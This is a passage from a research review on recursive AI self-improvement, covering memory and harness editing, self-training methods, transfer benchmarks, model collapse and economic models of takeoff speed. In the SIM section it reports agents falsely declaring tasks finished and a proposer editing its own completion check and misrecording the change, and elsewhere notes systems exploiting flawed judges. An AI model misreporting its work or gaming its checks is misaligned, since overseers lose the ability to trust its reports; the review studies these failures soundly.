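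Accepted patches broke 4 of the 42 development tasks (about 10%) that the agent had been solving every time. Rerunning an identical memory "broke" 26% of such tasks by chance. This comparison somewhat understates how often patches break tasks, because the gate had selected them partly for doing well on those tasks. In another run, Yu, Wu and colleagues required only that each patch fix the failures it targeted, and ignored losses on development tasks. All three resulting memories scored 14 to 18 points above the starting memory on the held-out tasks. In this setting, the no-loss requirement mostly kept out useful changes, though three patches are too few to show that a system can safely do without it.

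### What the patches achieved

The agent solved 54.1% of the held-out tasks with its initial memory, which contained no skills. In the run where the gate did admit patches, this rose to 64.5% with the first accepted memory and 71.5% with the second, then fell to 63.4% by the end. The second rise is evidence that one memory improvement can build on another, and the fall shows that later patches can undo much of the gain. In a different run, the agent solved only 57.9% with the final memory. The log showed that a faulty connection to the memory had kept the agent from using it on any of the 86 tasks.

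Yu, Wu and colleagues built the retail memory from the failures of one mid-sized model, Doubao 2.0 Pro, and gave it unchanged to other models. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 72.4% to 87.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%. These figures cover all 114 retail tasks, including the 28 that the researchers used to build or screen the memory. Across four benchmarks, success rose in 35 of 37 model-benchmark pairs, but only 12 of the gains were statistically clear.

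Keeping track of goals in working memory helped much more than storing skills. On the retail tasks, Doubao solved 58.1% with neither, 60.1% with skills alone, 82.0% with working memory alone and 83.6% with both. Yet most of Recuris's accepted edits added skills. Eight accepted patches added 51 skills, revised two and removed none. Recuris also redesigned parts of its memory, for instance by adding a field that tracks whether a customer's request is authorised.

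The method also needs tasks that have something in common. On a benchmark of unrelated terminal tasks, the gate admitted no patch in 13 runs. Recuris then tried learning from failed attempts at the same task. Out of 87 tasks, 23 more were solved when four attempts were allowed instead of one. Learning between attempts added only two more, which could be due to chance.

### Remembering earlier attempts at improvement

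Yu, Xia and colleagues gave a memory to the improvement procedure, whereas the memories in Recuris help an agent do its tasks. One language-model role proposes edits to an agent's harness and another chooses among them. The Self-Improvement Memory (SIM) files each chosen edit under the problem it was meant to solve. It also records the reason for the edit, the tasks it was expected to fix, the tasks it did fix, and the model and benchmark used. The proposer must predict which tasks an edit will fix before the edit is tested, much as Yang's design requires, so a mistaken explanation shows up in the record.

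In one entry, an agent had to set up a server where a user could upload a web page. It declared the job finished without creating the user's account, and the original harness only asked whether it was sure. An edit made the harness block completion if commands had failed or never run, and successful attempts rose from one in five to all five.

The work then moved to a harder benchmark, where one task was to find a low-cost layout of optical channels. The agent stopped at the first valid layout, and the check let it finish because its commands had run without errors. With SIM, the proposer read why the check existed, kept it and added a reminder to look for a better solution. In a second run from the same harness without SIM, the proposer edited the check four times, including twice to repair deadlocks, and wrongly recorded it as its own earlier work. Even with SIM's history, two attempts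 to make the agent look for better solutions fixed neither of the tasks they targeted. SIM kept a record of both failures.

The best evidence comes from ten pairs of coding runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same evolved harness and had the same number of rounds and candidate edits, but only one used SIM. The average score started at 18.4% and rose to 19.3% without SIM and 21.7% with it. The 2.36-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), and the run with SIM scored higher in nine of the ten pairs. However, the gain is small, at about four more successes in 165 attempts.

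Keeping the diagnoses without the edits and their results helped less consistently. In six comparisons, this version scored from 1.8 points below to 2.4 points above having no memory, while the full record always scored highest. Each result comes from a single run. SIM gives the improvement procedure better information but doesn't change how it searches for edits.

### A model that writes its own lessons

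A memory affects a model only when the harness puts it into the prompt. A lesson stored in the weights is always present. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model writes "self-edits" that specify its own training data and, optionally, settings for the training. To learn the contents of a passage, it works like this:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several possible self-edits, such as different sets of training text.
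2. A separate copy of the model trains on each one.
3. The copies answer questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the self-edits that led to better answers, so it becomes more likely to write similar ones in future.

Step 4 makes the process recursive, because the model gets better at writing the material it learns from. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. SEAL restricts self-edits to data and settings, which a fixed training method then applies.

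Training directly on the passages gave 33.5% correct answers, and training on SEAL's self-edits gave 47.0%. The self-edits also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1. The method takes a lot of computation because the system has to train a copy of the model to judge each self-edit. Repeated updates can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old abilities. Repeatedly training a model on its own output carries a separate risk of collapse.

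### Moving experience into new weights

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) try to limit forgetting by storing new knowledge in new weights. They compare a deployed language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and can follow the present conversation but forms no lasting memories. Their model has several blocks of weights, some updated often and others rarely. From time to time, it stops taking in new information and "sleeps" in two stages.

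The first stage, consolidation, moves knowledge from a fast-changing block to a slower one:

1. The model calculates the next update to the fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block and trains only those. The aim is for the model with the update to behave as it did without it.
3. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

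The existing weights in the slower block stay frozen, which protects what they already store, but the model needs more weights as it learns. A practical version would include spare weights from the start and switch them on gradually, so it could eventually run out of them.

The second stage, "dreaming", extends SEAL. The model writes training texts and selects those likely to affect its weights most, plus a few at random. It receives a reward when a copy trained on one of the selected texts performs better. While writing, it also activates some unrelated weights at random, which is meant to connect different kinds of knowledge.

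On SEAL's test with a single passage, the full method answered 48.9% of questions correctly and SEAL answered 46.7%. With 200 passages at once, the scores were 46.2% and 43.2%. Without dreaming, the full method's scores fell to 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of its gain over ordinary training came from dreaming, the stage built on SEAL. Consolidation helped a model learn to translate two unfamiliar languages in sequence. A version with three consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, while a model that relied on its prompt lost most of its gains.

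*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) proposes a more temporary form of sleep, in which a model processes its recent text several more times before dropping it and stores the result in "fast weights" that serve as short-term memory. In its experiments, longer sleep improved reasoning about the dropped text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes that those experiments left open whether the method would help models trained on web text adapt to new material.

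### Agents that run the training

SEAL and the sleep method both leave the training procedure to people. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents redesign it. The agents worked on post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The model was a Nemotron with 30 billion weights, entered in a public competition on logical puzzles.

In each round, eight agents worked in parallel. One reran the baseline to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training method. They edited the code, launched the training and tested the results. Another agent summarised what had happened and fetched the competition's leaderboard. A meta-agent then rewrote the search policy, the instructions for what the next round's agents should try and avoid. People wrote the initial training code and a set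 of fixed rules, but did not intervene during the four rounds.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score of 0.86 put the model eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87.

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area. They raised its internal score on these from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When they later gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The internal score had become misleading, so the meta-agent revised the search policy to look for changes that might lower it while raising the leaderboard score, and round 4 gained another point.

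Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about what counts as evidence, beyond ordinary optimisation. That is partly fair, since the agents identified the misleading part of the metric and tested their explanation. But the fixed rules already required the meta-agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The system also checked the leaderboard every round, so the final score is not an entirely independent test. The experiment has been run only once, and a one-point gain in the last round is weak evidence that the new policy worked better.

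The weights did not improve recursively, because every round started again from the original model and the retrained models never ran the next round's research. Only the search policy carried over, which makes the system closer to SIM than to SEAL. An earlier version let specialised agents build on each other's unfinished work, but it failed. Shi and colleagues think that uncontrolled differences accumulated along with the intended changes, so results could not be compared reliably.

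### Reading a change and undoing it

Suppose the coding agent learns that a project's tests need a particular setting, and the project later drops that setting. If the lesson is stored as a memory entry, a person can find, read and delete it. This also matters for safety, because agents can learn unsafe behaviour from their memories.

Deleting an entry may not undo every change it caused. In A-MEM, a new note can alter the descriptions of its neighbours, and those changes remain after the note is deleted unless the system kept the old versions. In Recuris, removing a bad skill could leave a near-duplicate in place, because the accepted memories contained 17 pairs of nearly identical skills. A person also can't tell from reading the entries which ones the agent will use, as shown by the memory that no task ever used.

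With SEAL, a person can read the training text before the model learns from it. After training, the lesson and any side effects are spread across weights that nobody can read as text. Restoring a saved copy of the model reverses an update exactly but also removes everything learned since. If the third of ten updates taught the model something bad, its owners would have to restore the copy saved after the second and repeat the last seven. Those seven would start from a different model and might produce different results.

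Keeping new knowledge in separate weights makes it only partly possible to undo an update. People could switch off the weights that a model added during sleep, but this would not restore the fast block, which the model has since updated. Starting every round from the same saved model, as A-Evolve-Training does, makes any round easy to discard but prevents the weights from building on earlier gains.

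## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and build on each other?

Most of the systems described so far raised their scores on some benchmark. Recursive self-improvement also requires those gains to carry over to held-out tasks and to exceed what the original system could achieve by using the same computation for more attempts. For the gains to compound, the improved system must be better at making the next improvement.

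Suppose the coding agent edits its harness for ten rounds and goes from solving 40 of 100 tasks to solving 60 of the same 100. Some of the 20 extra may come from notes that fit only those tasks, such as a reminder that one project keeps its settings in an odd place. Others may come from repeated attempts. If the original agent had a 40% chance on every task and the tests could identify any success, five independent attempts would solve about 92 tasks without any change to the agent. Real gains are smaller, because an agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others. The score could also rise steadily as the agent works through a list of obvious fixes, even if it never gets better at editing. Ruling out these explanations requires a test on held-out tasks, a run of the original agent with an equal budget, and a run in which the original agent makes every edit.

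### More attempts for the same computation

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the equal-budget comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method started from the same minimal harness and had five attempts per task. The table averages the results over three models. When test results were available, a task counted as solved if any attempt passed; otherwise, each method had to choose one answer.

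| Method | With test results | Without test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Five independent attempts | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 87.1% | 69.3% |
| Five versions of one shared harness | 79.0% | 67.4% |
| A harness rewritten for each task | 85.6% | 71.8% |

Rewriting the harness never beat the best simple method. The best shared harness solved 69.7% of tasks with one attempt at each, hardly more than the original, so most of its apparent gain came from allowing five attempts per task.

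A better harness might be reusable, while extra attempts must be repeated on every new task. To test this, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% with both the original harness and the evolved one.

Harness editing did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. With 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could edit its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups. Wang and colleagues suggest that most Terminal-Bench tasks need little more than a command line, whereas unfamiliar games leave more room for useful tools and give more detailed feedback. These gains pass the equal-budget test, but they aren't evidence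 of whether improvements transfer to new tasks, because the agents adapted each harness to a single game.

### How far do the gains travel?

In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in stages. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, has six games in three pairs, one pair each for planning, reasoning and exploration. They tested three methods: ACE, which edits a playbook; Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which edits prompts, tools and code; and Hyperagents. Each agent practised on one game and revised itself after each new task, while its model stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues then compared the agent's first and last versions on the same test tasks.

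| What the agent faces after practice | Cases in which it improved |
|---|---|
| Practice tasks it has already seen | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
| The other game in the pair | 9 of 18 |
| A game from another pair (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

The agents usually learned something that applied to new tasks in the same game. In other games, practice helped only about half the time, and it mattered which game they practised on first. Practice on a reasoning game called Hero improved all three methods on its partner, Sweepmine, but practice on Sweepmine made all three worse at Hero. Hyperagents that practised on Combat scored 1.191 on Farm, slightly above the 1.179 scored by those that practised on Farm itself.

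These counts don't show how large each change was. On new tasks of the same difficulty, Hyperagents' score rose from 0.597 to 1.433 on Combat, while AHE's fell from 1.105 to 1.080 on Farm. Two of the games have only five test tasks each, so a single task can change their scores a lot.

The choice of practice tasks also affected the result. Hyperagents that practised on one fixed Combat task scored 0.772 on new tasks, compared with 1.433 for those that practised on varied tasks of the same difficulty. On harder tasks the gap was wider, with scores of 0.507 and 1.314.

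### Limiting what the search can memorise

A harness search reuses the same practice tasks in every round, so it has many chances to fit their peculiarities. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, borrow a remedy from statistics called regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its data. Their system, published in September 2026, can still edit any part of the harness, but it limits which edits it proposes and keeps:

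- The number of separate edits in a proposal falls over the run. In round *t* of *T*, the limit is *b*min + (*b*max − *b*min) × ½(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)). With limits of 5 and 1, for example, it would fall from 5 to 3 at the halfway point and 1 at the end, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped.
- Before any testing, a critic reads each proposal and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the practice benchmark.
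- A candidate's score may not fall below the best score so far by more than the variation seen when the unchanged harness runs repeatedly. This stops a series of small losses from passing as noise.
- A candidate that uses more computation must gain enough to justify the cost.
- The system marks parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains for deletion.

It also records failed ideas. If progress stalls, it reserves some edits for parts of the harness that it hasn't yet tried to change.

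Xia and colleagues evolved one harness on 120 legal tasks, then tested it on 40 held-out legal tasks and three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Harness | Practice tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Evolved without the limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

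The unrestricted search gained 3.4 points on its practice tasks but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while RRSI gained 1.1 points on the practice tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. Four earlier methods also beat RRSI on the practice tasks, but none gained more than about a point on the other benchmarks, and two scored below the original harness.

The gains also carried over to other tasks and to a weaker model. A harness evolved on Terminal-Bench raised the score on a separate set of software repairs from 82.0 to 83.8. In engineering design, where simulators rather than AI judges do the scoring, the score on an unseen benchmark rose by 4.3 points. A harness evolved with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised a weaker model's Terminal-Bench score from 11.2 to 14.6.

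RRSI is good evidence that harness improvements can transfer to related work. But the edited harness used 55% more tokens per attempt than the original, and Xia and colleagues did not test the original with those extra tokens used for more attempts, so some of the gain may come from additional computation. The model that proposes the edits stays the same throughout, so the experiment does not test whether improvement speeds up.

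### Skills from people and skills from models

Skills are a useful test of transfer because both people and models can write them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much they help. People wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution. According to *SoK* (2026), these skills raised the average pass rate in the first version of the benchmark by 16.2 points, from 24.3% to 40.6% after rounding. With skills that the models wrote for themselves, the pass rate was 1.3 points lower than with no skills.

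The current version covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Human-written skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Li and colleagues tested model-written skills on three of the combinations, where they lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, or writing it took effort away from the task. In other cases the skill was confidently written but wrong.

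Human-written skills helped most where models probably knew least about the procedures, adding 28.8 points in natural science compared with 9.7 in mathematics. When the agent wrote its own skills instead, it had to write them before solving the task, so it could mostly just restate what it already knew.

Later methods use more information when writing skills. *SkillJuror* (2026) describes SkillGen, which draws skills from both successful and failed attempts, and a benchmark for methods that extract skills from code repositories or documents. The agents on ARC-AGI-3 likewise wrote their skills and tools while they could see how the game responded. Experience does not guarantee a large benefit, though, since Recuris's skills had a small effect.

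### Does a better system improve itself faster?

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write useful changes from the ability to benefit from them. For gains to compound, the ability to write useful changes has to grow.

To look for signs of compounding, Xu and colleagues broke the final versions of their agents into 915 separate changes. About 88% were to prompts or memory and 12% to the rest of the harness. None altered the improvement procedure, although Hyperagents had permission to edit it.

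A follow-up on the game Combat applied the Hyperagents method to an existing harness and explicitly allowed it to change its own improver. The score rose from 0.751 to 1.326. With the improver fixed, the score still rose to 1.207, which is about four-fifths of the gain. The remaining fifth may come from better improvement methods, but one game is too little to establish that.

Similarly, most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain did not depend on a better editor, and the head start that Hyperagents carried over from other tasks had mostly faded after 200 rounds. These results suggest that a better improver helps somewhat, but they are little help in estimating the rate that economic models of acceleration depend on.

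### Learning from one's own output

Some loops stall because they add no new information. When a model repeatedly revises its own text, the gains usually stop within a few rounds, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* notes. Training on self-generated text can do lasting damage. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes what happens when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output. In this "model collapse", as *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) summarises it, the range of outputs narrows, rare content disappears, and performance eventually falls.

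Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why copying gives a system no reason to improve. Let *Q* be the distribution of the current model's outputs and *R* that of its successor. If the successor trains to predict the current model's output, its average loss is:

loss = *H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q* ‖ *R*)

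*H*(*Q*) is the randomness of the current model's output, which the successor cannot change. *D* measures how much the successor differs from the current model. It reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy.

A model that learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's outputs copies it imperfectly. Suppose a model produces a certain phrase 1% of the time, and its successor reproduces the frequencies in 100 samples. The phrase has a 37% chance of not appearing in those samples, and if it doesn't appear, no later generation can produce it. In this simplified model, diversity can be measured as the chance that two random outputs differ. With *N* samples per generation, that chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/*N* each time. With 100 samples, 37% of the original diversity would remain after 100 generations.

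Neural networks do more than copy frequencies, so this calculation does not predict how fast a real model would collapse. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, a model's accuracy hardly changed over repeated rounds of self-training, but the model became steadily more overconfident, which an accuracy benchmark would miss. Collapse is not inevitable, though. When the model trained with a single pass over exact samples of its own output, the randomness of that output stayed level for five rounds.

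### How much outside information is enough?

Mixing in outside data changes the result. Suppose each new model learns partly from a fixed outside source and partly from its predecessor. If the outside share is ½, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on, only a tenth of the original error remains after nine rounds, and the error eventually vanishes. If the shares are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. Zenil and colleagues use this calculation, which ignores sampling noise, to correct the stronger claim that the outside share must stay above some fixed minimum. Whether the error vanishes depends instead on the total correction over time.

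Zenil and colleagues accept that the correction need not be data, and that a system can improve using examples it generates itself if an independent check determines which ones succeed. That check could be the rules of chess, a program's measured running time or a proof checker. Their argument therefore applies to loops in which the same family of models supplies the proposals, the training targets and the judgement. It does not apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose tests run real code, or to RRSI.

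For open-ended improvement, they think a system also needs "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing their consequences. They count any neural network that does this reliably, even without a separate symbolic component. Coding agents and theorem provers already do some of this. The title's claim that the singularity is "not near" without such synthesis is therefore much weaker than it sounds, because the argument gives no reason to think that current AI systems lack the ability.

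Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that a closed system can master any ability. Schaul sets three conditions:

- Feedback must be informative and stay in line with what an outside observer wants.
- The system's experience must cover everything the observer cares about.
- The system must have enough memory and computing power.

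The disagreement is mostly about what "closed" means. Schaul's system takes in nothing new once it starts, but its builders can include a reliable evaluator. Schaul's example contains a proof checker, a list of conjectures and an agent that earns a point for each new verified proof. The agent also accumulates reusable lemmas, and the observer waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. For Zenil and colleagues, this system is not closed in the relevant sense, because the agent's beliefs cannot change what the checker accepts.

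Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem. In other fields, a system can learn to exploit a flawed judge, and more training corrects that behaviour without fixing the judge. Schaul proposes many narrow "language games", each with its own reliable score, and a further critic that selects which games are worth playing. This makes each judge easier to build, but the critic must also stay reliable.

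### Sound feedback, failed training

Gains can collapse even when the feedback is reliable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on programming problems. The model received a reward only when its code ran correctly, so the feedback came from outside the model. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

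That curve comes from a single run with REINFORCE, a simple training method. Lin also ran chains of ten shorter training periods, each starting from the model the previous one produced. The drops within each period were smaller, but the model still finished at an average of 11.8% on Lin's held-out problems over five chains. GRPO, a more stable method, finished at 20.7%. REINFORCE reached 22.2% over three chains with a rule for stopping soon after the expected peak. All of these averages are below the untrained model's 25%.

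Lin suggests that training first strengthens useful behaviors, then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. If so, the feedback condition held but the coverage condition failed. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) found a related problem in four families of code models retrained on their own output for five rounds. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks than it had at the start, whether the model itself or an outside check selected which code to keep.

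Agents that edit only their harness cannot damage their model's weights in this way, but their search can still narrow. In SelfImprove-Bench, only 11% of the changes that agents kept related to exploration. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and RRSI's reserved edits push the search towards neglected options.

When weights do change, saved copies limit the damage. Lin restarted training from copies saved at three points in the long training run. After 20 more steps, the copy from step 50 solved 81% of problems, the one from step 100 solved 77% and the one from step 150 solved none. Even GRPO combined with early stopping did not always prevent collapse. One of its three chains was still solving about a third of its problems after nine periods, then fell to zero in the tenth.

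## How fast could self-improvement go?

In the experiments with coding agents, using a better improver helped somewhat. How fast a system could improve itself depends on whether that benefit grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists have modelled these two effects in ordinary research since the 1990s, and several have now applied their models to AI research done by AI. The models are exact, but their inputs are rough estimates. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, whose staff, revenue and computing power are growing at the same time.

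### A model with one unknown

Let *S* be the quality of an AI system's software, measured by how much the system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose AI does all the research on improving *S*, so doubling *S* doubles the research done each month. Let *E* be the total research effort so far. Ideas get harder to find as *E* grows, and the number *r* expresses how much harder: it is the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles. (In the coding agent's ten rounds, *r* meant something else, the size of each gain compared with the last.) In suitable units, with a constant *k*:

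*S* = *E*ʳ

research effort per month = *k* × *S*

Each doubling of *S* requires *E* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the doubling before it. But the system now works twice as fast. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last. The work is done twice as fast, so the doubling lasts twice as long. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last and lasts 0.71 times as long. The table starts from a first doubling of 12 months.

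| *r* | First four doublings, in months | If the pattern continued |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | *S* grows by the same amount each year |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | *S* doubles every year |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | *S* becomes infinite after about 9 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | *S* becomes infinite after about 3.4 years |

Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1, which is a version of the premise that Good's argument left unstated.

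No real quantity can become infinite, so the last two rows must stop being accurate at some point. If software could improve by only ten more doublings, or about a thousandfold, then with *r* = 2 the first five would take 34 months and the last five would take 6. A ceiling therefore limits the total improvement, but progress could still be very fast shortly before reaching it.

### What the model leaves out

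The model begins with AI already doing all the research and leaves out how much faster research becomes at that moment. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden add this initial speed-up as a separate quantity, along with the distance to the limits of software and a penalty for working in parallel. They include the penalty because some research steps have to wait for others, so a thousand copies of a researcher can't do a thousand days' work in one day. Overall, they guess that software improvements alone would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These probabilities depend heavily on the values they chose.

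Research also involves delays that more thinking cannot eliminate. A better training recipe is of little use until somebody trains a model with it, which can take months. Better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so these delays could shrink, but the simple model omits them.

Treating software quality as a single number also hides the limits set by parts of the process that AI can't improve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a training process with two equally costly parts, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI reduced the cost of that part to almost nothing, the whole process would still cost about half as much as before. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other part too. They think such spurts are likely because AI is better at work that takes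 few resources to check, such as making a program run faster, than at work that takes many, such as designing a new type of network.

A surge might also make AI much better at optimising algorithms without making it much better at the messier tasks that most of the economy depends on. On the other hand, the model leaves out a feedback loop that would speed up progress, in which a more capable AI earns more money to pay for more chips and data.

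### How large is *r*?

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treated the speed of self-improvement as a question about returns on reinvested thinking, meaning how much a mind gains by using its improved intelligence to improve itself further. Part of Yudkowsky's case for high returns was that evolution did not need many times longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that natural selection did not meet steeply diminishing returns to brainpower. This is some evidence about brains, but it does not provide a value of *r* for software.

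By 2025 there were data on software, and Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. This is compatible with past software progress having needed ever more researchers to avoid slowing down. An automated research workforce would improve along with the software, but it is an open question whether it would improve enough to overcome diminishing returns.

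When research and its results both grow at steady rates, *r* is roughly one growth rate divided by the other. Cunningham and colleagues take an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so algorithms become three times as efficient. They assume that research effort, which includes staff and experiments, also triples each year:

*r* ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

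This result is exactly on the dividing line, so small changes in the data would shift it to one side or the other. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, which range from 1.5 times for small models to 10 times for the entire process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, those figures would give an *r* of about 0.4 and 2.1, nearly the whole range of the table. The estimates measure different things, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller than this, but no one has estimated *r* precisely enough to say which row applies.

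The simple model also assumed that doubling *S* doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption and multiply three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in staff or computing power, if:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

The first quantity is *r*, which they set at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the third quantity at about 6.5. The second would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

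The estimate of the actual speedup per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early estimates of how much AI sped up engineers were not clearly above zero, while Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. This makes the product of the three quantities about 0.6, and each doubling of software quality would take about a third longer than the last if staff and computing power stayed fixed.

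Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, which would put the product further below the threshold of 1. But the estimate is an average over a period when AI's contribution was growing quickly, so the latest models may add more per point. If the same 16 points had brought a twelvefold gain, the product would have been just above 1.

### Can more thinking replace more computing power?

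AI research needs ideas and experiments to test them. If AI supplied a hundred times as much thinking but an AI company had no more chips, research might speed up a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether thinking and computing power are substitutes or complements. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, compares substitutes to butter and margarine, where more of one makes up for less of the other. Complements are like left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones.

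In research, thinking and experiments could be substitutes because careful thinkers learn more from each experiment. They might choose better ideas to test, or design a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. Thinking and experiments could instead be complements because researchers eventually have to test ideas at scale, and extra ideas have to wait to be tested.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how total research effort changes in a standard formula when thinking increases a hundredfold and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

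| σ | Total research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times as much, and never more than that |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times as much |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what each case implies for a system that improves its software on a fixed stock of chips. If thinking and computing power are substitutes, growth becomes explosive whenever *r* is above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly 1 and both are equally important, *r* must be above 2. If they are complements, the shortage of computing power eventually caps research effort. Growth could then explode only if ideas became so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers would make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

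They then tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to this by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers look like substitutes. The first version of the analysis gave σ = 2.58.

The second version counted frontier experiments, which are large enough to be informative about a company's biggest models, instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so fast that each frontier experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests that researchers cannot do without them. The estimate in this version was −0.10, not statistically different from zero, the value for perfect complements.

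The two answers have opposite implications, and the data are not enough to establish which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so its effect cannot be estimated. The first version has better data but a different weakness. If it were correct, adjusting for the size of the training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

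Computing power could also hold progress back through the algorithms themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic advances pay off mainly in large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising *A* further has no effect until *T* grows. AI researchers could then make brilliant discoveries that would be of no use until more chips were available. A less worrying explanation for the same pattern may be that companies whose training runs keep growing look for algorithms that suit large runs. If so, researchers with fixed computing power might find other kinds of improvement.

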